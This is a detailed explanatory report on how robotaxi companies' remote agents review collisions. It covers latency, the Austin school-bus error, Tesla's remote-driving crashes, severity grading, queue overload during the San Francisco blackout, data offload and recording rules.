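A camera low on the bumper would cover that strip of road, but it would not show what is under the car. Rewinding the video can help, because an agent who sees a person fall in front of the car and never reappear should suspect that they are underneath. An agent with only the live view would have no reason to suspect this. In both cases, the safe response is to keep the car still until someone at the scene has looked underneath.

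### Lost detail

The mobile network also limits what the agent can see. One full high-definition camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 1.5 gigabits of raw data per second. If the car can send 15 megabits a second (an assumed figure), its software has to shrink that data a hundredfold, and several cameras need even more compression. Compression discards fine detail and reuses parts of earlier frames where little seems to have changed.

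Low resolution makes small objects hard to identify. If a camera covers 90 degrees with 1,920 pixels, an object 18 inches wide and 100 feet away is about 18 pixels across. Reducing the picture to 640 pixels wide leaves about 6. An agent can notice an object at that size but often can't tell what it is, particularly at night.

None of the seven companies gave the resolution of its agents' video in its letter. James Owens wrote that Nuro's system adapts to network conditions, which probably means that picture quality falls when the signal is weak. If so, an agent handling a crash in an area with poor coverage would see a worse picture and might not know what is missing. The company can recover full-quality recordings from the car later, but the agent has to decide whether to call an ambulance before then.

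### A fraction of a second

Even a good picture reaches the remote agent after a slight delay. After receiving the companies' letters, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked follow-up questions and published the companies' figures for one-way latency.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
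| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Tesla and Aurora gave no figures, which is a more serious omission for Tesla because its agents can drive.

A car moving at 8 mph travels 1.8 feet during Waymo's 150-millisecond delay and 3.5 feet during Motional's 300-millisecond delay. At 25 mph, it travels 5.5 and 11 feet. A Motional agent watching a car at 25 mph would therefore see it about two-thirds of a car's length behind its real position. The agent's reply would take another 80 milliseconds to reach the car.

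The companies reply that this delay matters much less for advice than for driving. A remote driver who sees an obstacle 11 feet late brakes 11 feet late, but a remote agent only makes a suggestion, which the ADS checks against the current scene before acting. Nalevanko wrote that a Zoox car would not follow guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the agent's picture was out of date. McNamara gave the example of a Waymo car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had spotted a cyclist about to enter that path. According to Interiano, Aurora's trucks are designed to stay safe even if the agent never answers.

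Senator Markey's office is not persuaded. It takes the fact that several companies designed their cars to pull over when the connection is poor as an admission that the cars need timely help. That seems too strong, since a car that can stop safely without help depends less on the connection than one that can't. The office also notes that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

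The companies are mostly right that video delay matters little when the car is stationary. A picture from a parked car is just as useful 300 milliseconds later, and an agent needs several seconds to understand it. When the car is moving, the agent's reaction time still matters more than the delay. A car at 25 mph travels about 180 feet in the five seconds an agent might take to recognise a problem, compared with 11 feet during Motional's 300-millisecond delay.

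The argument is weaker when the ADS requests help identifying something. The ADS can check a suggested path for obstacles, as it did with the cyclist, but it has much less to check an answer against when it requested help because its own sensor data was inconclusive. The request to confirm a collision may be one of these cases.

Most experiments on remote operation have tested tasks other than reviewing a collision. The senator's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In Bogg and Birrell's study, supervisors did best with five vehicles, but they had been observing the vehicles all along. An agent reviewing a collision has only one car to look at but did not see how it got there. Neither result shows how long the agent needs to understand the scene, or how often agents misread it.

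### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop signs on the driver's side. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus.

The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out, and another car followed. Nobody was hurt. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary report on investigation HWY26FH007.

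The car had acted correctly on its own until the agent's answer caused it to make a mistake. The morning was clear, the road was dry, and the question needed only a yes or no. If a trained agent can get that wrong, an agent can also wrongly answer that a car has not hit anyone.

The NTSB has not published the reason for the error. The agent may have had a poor view, or looked at a moment when the flashing lights were off. A bus's stop sign is about 18 inches across, so it could be hard to make out in a small or heavily compressed picture. The four cars that had already driven past may have made the bus look as if it was not loading. Waymo measures its agents on both speed and accuracy, which could encourage quick answers.

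Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or received an outdated picture, but neither explanation looks likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents with Philippine licences work in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second in the picture should not have mattered, because the Waymo and the bus were both standing still and another car had time to pass between the question and the answer.

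Waymo told regulators that on 17 November 2025 it finished a software fix for its cars passing school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency counted happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If agents' answers caused some of these incidents, improving the car's recognition of buses would help prevent those only if it also led the car to ask less often or to reject wrong answers.

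The case is weaker evidence about how staff review collisions. The agent was answering a routine request, and the NTSB did not identify the agent's team at Waymo. Someone handling a collision can replay the video, speak to the rider and ask a colleague. If an agent wrongly answers "no" to a collision alert, the car should still pull over, because its design does not require confirmation. But the mistake could delay the call to 911, and Waymo has not disclosed whether a car can resume its trip after an agent dismisses an alert.

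### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's crash reports describe a different kind of error, made while the remote agent was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three cases. In July 2025, an employee in a car in Austin asked for help because the automated driving system would not move forward. The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, went up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote driver in Austin, who had taken over to help with navigation, hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a remote driver in Houston was getting a car out of a dead-end road when it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph.

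UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later count by Electrek, reports two more crashes since then, both in August 2026. In Dallas, a remote driver touched a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while trying to pass between it and a concrete mixer. In Austin, another remote driver hit a dumpster at about 1 mph while steering between it and a utility pole.

The Houston crash is weak evidence that the screen was at fault, since a driver in the car might also have missed a stump in the grass. A fence and a barricade are much easier to see. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the crashes into them raise questions about "what the teleoperator can see in both coverage and resolution", and about latency (*Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*).

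Latency could have contributed to the faster crashes. Tesla has not given a figure for the delay, but if it were 300 milliseconds, a car going 8 mph would move 3.5 feet before the remote driver saw it move. At 0.4 mph, it would move only about two inches, so the remote driver in Dallas more likely misjudged the space beside the car or could not see it. The two August crashes are therefore the best evidence in Tesla's reports that the area right next to the car is hard to judge on a screen.

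These crashes do not show how often remote drivers make such mistakes. Every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, as Electrek points out, because the reports cover only crashes. Tesla has not disclosed how many times its staff have driven cars remotely without hitting anything. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) found that none of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Those companies do not let their agents drive, so the comparison reveals little about whether their agents see any better than Tesla's.

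An agent reviewing a collision usually has an easier task than a remote driver, because the car is stationary and the agent does not have to steer. The tasks become more alike when the agent has to get the car out of the road, as in Santa Monica. The automated driving system drove the car there, but the agent decided to send it to the kerb and needed to know that nobody was lying in front of it or against its side. Tesla's remote drivers misjudged the space close to the car around fences and parked cars, and a person is harder to allow for because they can move or fall under the wheels.

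## Grading the collision and sending help

After looking at the scene, staff have to act on what they think happened, usually before they are sure. No company has published the order in which its staff take these decisions, but the duties they described to Senator Markey imply something like this:

| Decision | What staff need to know | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
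| Treat the alert as a real impact | Video of the moment, where the blow landed | An interrupted trip | The car may leave an injured person behind |
| Assume someone is hurt or under the car | Who was near the car before the impact, and where they are now | A blocked lane and a wasted search | Nobody looks for the person |
| Keep the car still | Whether anyone is against it or beneath it, and what traffic is coming | Another vehicle may hit it | It may drag someone |
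| Call 911 | The exact place and the apparent injuries | Dispatchers and an ambulance lose time | The injured person depends on passers-by |
| Speak to riders and police | Who is in the car, who is in charge at the scene | The agent stops watching the car | Riders may step into traffic, and police have to guess what the car will do |
| Send a crew | Whether the car can drive, how far away the crew is | The crew is missing elsewhere | Police or firefighters move the car |
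| Stop other cars | Whether the cause could recur | Stranded riders and blocked streets | A second collision of the same kind |

### Holding the car

Staff can't make these decisions strictly in order, because a Waymo car may finish pulling over before they have decided whether the impact was real. On a slow street, they would do better to hold the car still before investigating.

Motional's agents may be able to stop a car mid-pullover. In the company's letter, Samuel Wempe wrote that an agent can direct a car to stop safely while staff assess an emergency scene. Ryan McNamara's letter for Waymo does not mention a command to stop a car mid-pullover. If Waymo's agents have no such command, the software alone controls what the car does in the first few seconds.

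The industry has published guidance on that part of the response. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Immediate Post-Crash Behaviors* (2025) divides a crash into five stages and focuses on the one immediately after impact. It recommends how to design and evaluate the car's decisions at that stage to prevent further injuries and second crashes. SAE International's 2023 guidance on remote assistance covers the exchange between car and staff, including what should trigger a request and what data might help an agent answer it.

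An agent checking for someone under the car could start with a headcount. If the replay shows three people near the car before the impact and the live picture shows two, one person is missing. The agent can then decide that the car should stay where it is without seeing an injury or even being sure there was an impact.

### Calling 911 and talking to people

A late ambulance does far more harm than a needless emergency call, though needless calls do some harm too. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told city supervisors that a high volume of 911 calls can delay help for people in life-and-death situations, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If a late ambulance is 50 times as bad as a needless call (an assumed figure), staff should call whenever the chance of an injury is above about 2 per cent. The chance is higher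 than that for almost any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist, so staff should call before they know how badly the person is hurt.

The agent's distance from the scene complicates the call. American phone networks normally send a 911 call to a dispatch centre near the caller, so an agent in Michigan who dialled 911 about a crash in California would reach a centre in the wrong state. The agent needs a direct number for the centre near the crash, or a service that transfers the call. The dispatcher will want to know whether the person is conscious and breathing, which is hard to tell from a car's exterior cameras.

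Meanwhile, customers, the authorities and other road users need attention. KPMG (2024), a consultancy, drew on the 2023 guidance to list remote help for these people separately from remote help for vehicles. Waymo's event response team also has to collect data for reports to regulators. One agent could not do all of this while watching the car and talking to a dispatcher. McNamara did not say how many team members work on each collision.

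The person the car hit is the hardest for agents to reach. None of the seven companies' letters describes a way for an agent to talk to someone lying in the road. Tesla's agents can lock and unlock the doors remotely, which would help paramedics get to an injured rider, but a person hit outside the car has to rely on whoever is nearby.

Police officers and firefighters need to know how to approach the car and how to keep it from moving while someone reaches underneath. The industry explains its vehicles to emergency crews in documents called first responder interaction plans. The consortium behind the SAE guidance recommends that every developer share a plan, keep it up to date and offer training, Government Fleet reported. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025. Training helps less if crews can't reach the company. Patrick Rabbitt of the San Francisco Fire Department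 told supervisors that firefighters can phone Waymo and ask an agent to move a car, but they can't always reach anyone, and agents sometimes can't move it.

### Stopping other cars

The cause of a collision may also be present in other cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation of the Santa Monica collision, lists an estimated 3,067 vehicles that used the same generation of Waymo's automated driving system. If a software fault caused one of them to hit someone, the others probably had it too.

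But staff can rarely establish that in the first few minutes, and stopping thousands of cars at once creates other dangers. Nicole DuPuis wrote that staff at May Mobility must break down an incident in detail and assess the risk before choosing between carrying on and taking specific precautions. That order seems right for most collisions, but not for a crash in which the car did something plainly wrong, such as driving on with a person underneath, because waiting for a full analysis exposes more people to the same fault.

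Staff can more easily keep other cars away from the scene. San Francisco's fire and emergency management departments want Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response program, told the city's supervisors at a March 2026 meeting that he could not commit to it then, according to KQED.

### How a severity grade works

Staff record their first judgment as a severity grade, which determines how many other people are told about the collision and how soon. On a hypothetical scale, a scrape against a parked car might be grade 3, which one agent handles and a reviewer looks at the next day. A possible minor injury might be grade 2 and involve a manager. Grade 1 would cover a serious injury or a trapped person. Staff would alert engineers, lawyers and executives at any hour and start retrieving the full recordings at once.

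The agent grades the collision on very little evidence, often a short clip and a live picture of a stationary car. If the agent gives a serious collision a low grade of 3, no engineer looks at the recordings that night, no manager asks where the pedestrian went, and nobody considers stopping other cars. The low grade therefore delays the review that would have corrected it. Cruise took about two hours to raise its grade after the October 2023 crash.

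Grades also affect how carefully people review a collision. A manager who opens a file marked "minor collision" expects one, and is more likely to accept a clip that ends early.

One remedy is to grade by the worst outcome that staff have not yet ruled out. An agent who can't account for a pedestrian would then choose grade 1 and lower it once someone at the scene had found them. This would cause some false alarms, but probably not many. If staff could not account for someone in a tenth of the roughly 120 crashes that NHTSA records each month, the rule would produce about 12 extra urgent reviews a month across the industry. The rule would work less well if staff applied it to every false impact alert, such as those set off by potholes, because managers who were repeatedly woken by false alerts would soon stop responding quickly.

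The companies keep their actual grades secret. Senator Markey asked for their escalation procedures, the rules for passing a problem to more senior staff. Waymo and May Mobility withheld theirs as confidential business information. Interiano confirmed that Aurora has such procedures but did not describe them, and Motional disclosed only that supervisors sit on site with its agents. Waymo also declined to describe any crashes or near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a missing pedestrian raises the grade at any of these companies, or who has the authority to lower it.

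### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

According to the NTSB's preliminary findings (investigation HWY26FH008), the Waymo car in the Santa Monica collision had dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 on a clear Friday morning. The empty car then turned left and drove north along 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went forward and ran across the road through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban.

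She had come from the car's left, so she was almost past it when it hit her at about 6 mph. If the car was braking at 0.7 g, it would have needed less than two feet to stop from that speed, so it was unlikely to run over her.

According to Waymo, the agent called 911 and sent the car to the kerb, where it waited until the police cleared it to leave.

The published times are approximate. Waymo's crash report, NHTSA's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), puts the collision at 8:28. Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* (2026) reports that, according to the Santa Monica police, officers responded at about 8:31. If both times are accurate, the police knew of the collision within about three minutes, but they may not have learned of it from Waymo. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary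 school* (2026) reports that witnesses called 911 from the pavement, and neither Waymo nor the investigators have published the time of the agent's call. A crossing guard and other children were nearby, so help would almost certainly have come without the agent.

Accounts of even this fairly simple collision differ on whether the girl was injured. The police said she was not. The NTSB recorded minor injuries that did not require medical transport, and Waymo's report to regulators lists a minor injury without a hospital visit. Paramedics or firefighters examined her before she went home. An agent grading the collision by speed and damage could have rated it near the bottom of a scale, while one who gave more weight to a car hitting a child outside a school would have rated it near the top. Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day, five days before it filed the written report, so senior staff evidently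 took the collision seriously.

Waymo's public account focused on the braking. The company said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The difference matters because a car braking at 0.7 g from that speed would travel about nine feet after contact instead of two. The comparison doesn't address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there, with double-parked cars and children around. The collision happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough and "Waymo's post-impact response".

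As part of that investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo when the car had requested remote help, where the agent was, how long the connection delay was, whether the car had detected a collision and whether anyone had verified it. It also asked how Waymo first learned of each incident and whether it took any cars off the road afterwards. The answers would settle most of what is unclear about the agent's first minute, but they are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. As of September 2026, the NTSB had published only its preliminary account, which contains no finding on the cause or on how well the agent performed.

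This collision was easier for the agent to handle than one that leaves a person hidden under the car. The ADS had detected the girl before the impact, so the alert could be matched to a person rather than just a jolt. She crossed most of the width of the car in daylight, in front of its cameras. She then stood up and walked away, and the agent could safely move the car once she was clearly on the pavement. The agent also had no passenger to look after. If she had fallen under the bumper and stayed there, the live picture could have shown an empty lane, and the same instruction to go to the kerb could have killed her.

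### When too many cars ask at once

Staff can make all of these decisions well and still be too late if other requests reach them first. They answered routine requests too late for this reason during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo blamed the backlog on "a concentrated spike" in requests to confirm that it was safe to go. It had introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. There was roughly one long stop for every four dark signals crossed, though not all of the nearly 1,600 stops happened at dark signals.

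Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is mostly fair, because each car did what its designers intended, and the designers could have predicted that hundreds of cars would send the same request within minutes of each other. But the software made the cars send those requests, and Waymo has since changed it.

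A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 154 arrive each minute, 10 per cent over capacity, the backlog grows by 14 a minute and reaches 420 cars after half an hour. A new request then takes three minutes to reach an agent. If requests fall to 10 per cent below capacity, clearing the backlog takes another half hour.

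Real delays can be worse than this, because stuck cars get in each other's way. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that pictures of the power cut showed some robotaxis blocking others. Agents may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith speculated that poor sorting and assignment of requests had made the delays longer than the shortage of agents alone would explain. In a later explanation, Waymo confirmed the backlog but didn't describe how it sorted the requests.

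The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services, company representatives told the hearing in March. Cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut, according to the SFCTA. It is unclear whether the same staff handled both the hotline and the cars, or whether two separate groups were overwhelmed at the same time.

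During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Waymo can now alert the fleet to a blackout, so cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", said Chinmay Jain, its director of product management (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also gave its hotline staff more training, improved its ability to add staff during large incidents, and created what the SFCTA calls a triage-type system for deciding which problems to handle first. Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people Waymo had added. Company representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

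Reducing the number of requests is probably better than adding staff, since halving the requests relieves the queue as much as doubling the staff and works immediately. But it only works for problems the company has foreseen. Missy Cummings argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

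Zoox has a more general method. Christopher Nalevanko wrote that the company tracks how busy its agents are in real time and, if necessary, calls in more agents, moves work to another centre or makes fewer cars available. Withdrawing cars works for any kind of surge, provided staff do it early enough. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service about 55 minutes after requests began to climb. Zoox has not published how busy its agents must be before it starts withdrawing cars, and its smaller fleet has not faced a comparable surge.

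### Where a collision alert waits

Waymo has not disclosed whether collision alerts have a separate queue. If the software matches alerts to certified agents, as it does other requests, the alerts go only to the event response team and don't wait behind questions about traffic lights. McNamara did not say whether the software does this, or whether an alert can interrupt a busy agent.

In the example with 420 waiting cars, a collision alert that joined the back of a shared queue would wait three minutes. If it went to the front, it would wait less than a second on average, because with 70 agents each taking 30 seconds per car, one finishes about every 0.4 seconds. This would barely delay the other cars.

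Alerts sent only to the event response team don't have to wait behind routine requests, but far fewer people can answer them. Suppose ten members are on duty and each collision occupies one of them for 20 minutes. That is plenty on a normal day, but if an earthquake caused 40 collisions within a few minutes, the team would take the first ten alerts at once and the last ten would wait an hour.

Staff would then have to choose which collisions to handle first, using grades based only on the alerts. Agents from the general pool could help by looking briefly at each collision, though Waymo doesn't train them for collisions. Without that check, a collision with a pedestrian would be among the last ten handled if it looked like a light bump.

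## Retrieving the full video and sensor logs

When staff grade a collision and send help, they rely on an alert, a live picture and perhaps a short replay. The car holds a much fuller record, which may show that they misjudged what happened. The company first transfers a short clip from the car over the mobile network and later the full record, usually at a depot. This process is called a data offload.

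### What the car records

A robotaxi's cameras record video, while its lidar and radar record how far away things are and how fast they move. The ADS also logs the objects it tracked, how it classified them, the path it planned and the commands it sent to the steering and brakes. The companies' letters to Senator Markey do not list what their cars save, but California's rules suggest what it includes. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can demand camera footage after a collision with the tracked objects marked on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the commands the ADS issued. It can also ask for plots of the distance between the car and whatever was in its path.

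A reviewer needs both the video and the log. When a Waymo killed KitKat, a cat in San Francisco, a shop's video showed the cat under the car, but only the car's log could show whether the automated driving system was still tracking the cat when the car pulled away.

If a remote agent was connected, there is also a record of the session. The company probably stores it on its own computers, in which case staff can open it without waiting for the car.

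### Why only a clip leaves at once

Video files are large and mobile connections are slow. The companies' letters give no recording or transfer rates, so the rates below are assumptions. The length and number of views come from the main video of the October 2023 Cruise crash. It ran for 45 seconds and had nine panes, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's inquiry, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator.

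Suppose each of nine cameras produces 5 megabits a second after compression. Forty-five seconds of video from all nine is then 2,025 megabits, or about 253 megabytes. If the car can send 15 megabits a second and the agent's live video uses 5, that leaves 10 for the clip, which takes about 3.4 minutes to arrive.

| What the car sends (all rates assumed) | Size | Time at 10 megabits a second | Time at 2 megabits a second |
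|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds from nine cameras | 17 MB | 14 seconds | 68 seconds |
| 45 seconds from one camera | 28 MB | 23 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| 45 seconds from nine cameras | 253 MB | 3.4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| The same 45 seconds, uncompressed | 76 GB | 17 hours | 3.5 days |
| Raw logs | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 46 days |

Nine high-definition cameras recording uncompressed video would fill a terabyte in about ten minutes, not counting lidar data. A 10-gigabit-per-second cable at a depot could copy a terabyte in 13 minutes, so most of the delay comes from getting the car to the depot.

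Cutting a clip short saves little time. With nine cameras, each extra second of video adds 4.5 seconds to the transfer. Ending the clip 20 seconds after the impact instead of three would therefore add about 77 seconds, which is worth the wait if the car pulled over during those 17 extra seconds of video.

Some of the most useful data is small enough to arrive almost instantly. A 45-second log with 100 speed readings a second, at 8 bytes each, is 36 kilobytes. Staff could use it to see whether the car moved after the impact, and roughly how far, before they had any video. The letters do not mention sending speed data ahead of the video.

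### From the street to the reviewer

A person or a program first has to choose where the clip starts and ends. A program will probably set both points by counting from the moment the ADS registered the impact. If the car touched someone twice, the program may count from the wrong contact and cut off the other one. It would be safer to end the clip only after the car has stood still for about ten seconds.

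Someone then has to mark the recording as urgent, and whether they do usually depends on the severity grade. If the grade is low, the data may stay in the car until its next routine visit to the depot. If the car keeps carrying passengers and its storage is nearly full, it may record over the collision. Recordings of impacts that the car didn't detect are at even greater risk, because nobody knows to save them until a complaint arrives.

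Recovering the car can take hours or days. Police may hold it as evidence, and the company may then need their permission to remove the storage drive. A fire or a hard crash can damage the drive, and a tow crew that cuts the power may interrupt a transfer.

Moving the car also changes the scene, since investigators can no longer see where it came to rest. The California DMV now requires that remote agents be able to stop a car in its path and keep it there. That would also let an agent stop a car while it is pulling over, an ability that Waymo did not mention in its February letter.

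Once the data reaches the company, software has to convert it into a form a person can watch and align the timestamps from the different sensors. An error of even a tenth of a second can make contact look like a near miss. A transfer may also stop partway through. If the software doesn't compare the files it received with those it expected, the reviewer may not notice that footage from one camera is missing.

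Staff can't use a recording until they know it has arrived. Ryan McNamara wrote in Waymo's letter that one of the typical shifts for its agents ends at 10 pm. If the event response team keeps the same hours, an agent who handles a collision at 9:30 pm may have left before the recording arrives at midnight, and it would go to colleagues who know the case only from notes. An automatic message to a shared channel is easy to overlook, and Cruise's staff missed a notification of this kind in 2023. The company should send the notification to a named person, with a deadline and a deputy who takes over if that person doesn't reply.

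The reviewer should then watch every camera view to the end. Watching nine 45-second views one after another takes less than seven minutes. Watching all nine in a three-by-three grid is quicker, but each view is then only 640 pixels wide on a high-definition screen, which makes small objects hard to identify.

Footage from the front cameras alone would not have been enough to review two of Waymo's collisions. A rear tyre hit KitKat, and a rear tyre stopped on the passenger's foot in Scottsdale.

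Photographs from the scene can show that a clip ended early. If the last frame shows the car beside a parked van and a photograph shows it one car length further on, the car moved after the clip ended. Anyone who opens the photographs can check this in a minute, without engineering knowledge. At Cruise, Quinn Emanuel could establish which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs showing that the car had moved.

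### A reviewer's checklist

No company has published the checklist its reviewers use. A reasonable one would include these steps:

1. Write down when the clip starts and ends, in seconds before and after the impact, and who or what chose those limits.
2. Check that the car is stationary in the last frame and in the same place as in the photographs.
3. Check the speed log for any movement after the impact.
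4. Count the people and animals near the car before the impact, and find each of them afterwards.
5. Open every camera view at full size and play it to the end.
6. Compare the objects in the ADS's log with the video, looking for any that it lost or misclassified.
7. Read the remote session log to see what the car asked, what the agent answered and when.
8. List any missing files, and name the person responsible for getting them.
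9. Raise the severity grade if anyone is unaccounted for, and tell everyone who received the earlier version.

The last step is easy to forget. People who have seen only a short clip may keep describing the collision as the clip showed it, even after a colleague has watched the rest of the video.

### How much the rules require

California requires every robotaxi in commercial service to have a data recorder, separate from any that other laws require. The recorder must store sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, until someone downloads it. The data must be kept for three years after the collision. The rule does not require any data from after the impact.

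An earlier draft of the rule, California DMV's *Express Terms* (2016), would have required the recorder to continue for at least five seconds after a collision or until the car stopped completely. The state law behind the rule mentions only the 30 seconds before a collision, according to bill text published by LegiScan, and the DMV may have dropped the extra seconds to match it. The department revised its rules again this year after an extensive public review (Awan, 2026, *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability, first responder coordination*). It did not restore the requirement to keep recording after a collision.

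International rules may go further. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation aims to set common safety requirements and a shared way of validating the vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An amendment proposed in March made images mandatory in the recording, from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The forum's experts proposed the same interval for a parallel global technical regulation.

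| Text | Before the event | After the event |
|---|---|---|
| California, current rules | At least 30 seconds | No requirement |
| California, 2016 draft | 30 seconds | At least 5 seconds, or until the car stops |
| UN, March 2026 proposal (images) | 7 seconds | 7 seconds |

The final UN text may have a different interval, because June's final round of changes also amended the data recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In May the working group was still planning guidance on access and on what counts as "readily accessible" data, according to another GlobalAutoRegs entry (2026). The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so these rules will first affect robotaxis in countries that do, such as Britain and Japan.

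Suppose a car starts to pull over one second after an impact and takes five seconds to do it. The UN proposal would capture the whole movement and one second more, while California's rule would not require any of it to be recorded. If the pullover started five seconds after the impact, the UN recording would end two seconds into it. California's rule is better for the period before the impact, because it would cover most or all of the roughly 25 seconds KitKat spent under the car, while a seven-second recording would miss most of them. The best rule would require California's 30 seconds before the impact and a recording that continues until the car's final stop.

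Even a longer recording would depend on the car detecting the collision. California's rule does not specify how the recorder should detect one. If the ADS misses a soft contact, the car may not preserve the preceding 30 seconds, and staff need the recording most in those cases.

The rule also applies only when the car is in autonomous mode, which the California DMV defines as the ADS performing the driving task. It therefore appears to exclude crashes that happen while a remote agent is driving, like those Tesla has reported in Texas.

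The DMV can ask for more than the 30 seconds of data the recorder must store. It can demand photographs and video of any incident, set a shorter deadline after a death or serious injury, and suspend the permit of a company that doesn't respond. It can't obtain footage that no longer exists, but companies probably keep far more than 30 seconds because their engineers need it to improve the software. When they apply for a permit, companies must also describe to the DMV how they collect crash data and investigate causes.

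### Logging the remote session

Senator Markey asked each company how it logs remote assistance and reviews it after a crash. All seven log it in some form, but they keep different records.

| Company | What it logs | Review it described |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every interaction between agent and car | Regular audits; event response team gathers photographs, police reports and sensor logs |
| Tesla | All remote actions | Weekly audits of selected sessions; relevant data reviewed after a crash |
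| Aurora | The session, from when the agent opens the tool, under the agent's user ID | Safety analysis if a session was active during a crash |
| May Mobility | Agents' proposals, in the car's log; a recording of the agent's screen | Detailed breakdown of the incident and a risk assessment |
| Zoox | Everything the agent enters | Further review or audit if necessary |
| Motional | Remote interactions | Review as part of incident investigations |
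| Nuro | Remote interactions, in detail | Analysis of safety performance |

Aurora's approach makes it easy to tell who was connected and when they started looking. Interiano also wrote that when an agent makes a mistake, the company investigates how it happened and may change its tools or processes. That is sensible, because an agent may give a wrong answer when the picture is poor or the question is badly worded.

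Investigators need more than a log of answers to tell these causes apart. When a Waymo agent in Michigan wrongly answered that a school bus in Austin did not have its signals on, the log would have shown "No" and the time. To find out why the agent got it wrong, an investigator would also need the picture on the agent's screen at that moment, with the same compression and delay. The car's full-quality video could be misleading, because it might show the bus's stop signs clearly when the agent could not see them.

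May Mobility is the only company whose letter mentions recording agents' screens. Nicole DuPuis wrote that the company records them for training and to improve its operations, and that it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent after the session ends. The screen recording may be the only copy of what the agent saw. The company permanently deletes its logs and data when their retention periods end, but did not say how long those periods are. California's rules for remote assistants require companies to keep records of agents' training and certification, but not of their sessions.

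### Who can open the footage

The footage can show injured people, passengers' faces and the fronts of people's homes, so companies have good reason to limit who can see it. Waymo limits each agent's account to the tools that the agent is certified to use. Zoox does not let its agents see riders' personal information or take sensitive material out of the operations centre. These rules cover agents at work, but the letters do not say which engineers, lawyers or managers can open a crash recording afterwards.

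Karen Steakley wrote that Tesla's vehicle data stays inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. This protects riders' privacy on ordinary trips, but if the software does not register an impact as a safety-critical event, staff may need another reason to open the recording. Steakley did not say whether a complaint from a pedestrian would be enough.

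Under California's privacy rule, a company must either tell passengers in writing what personal information the ADS collects beyond what it needs to drive safely, and how the company will use that information, or make it anonymous. The rule does not require the company to give this notice to pedestrians whom the car films or hits. Video from the outside cameras is probably exempt, because the ADS needs it to drive.

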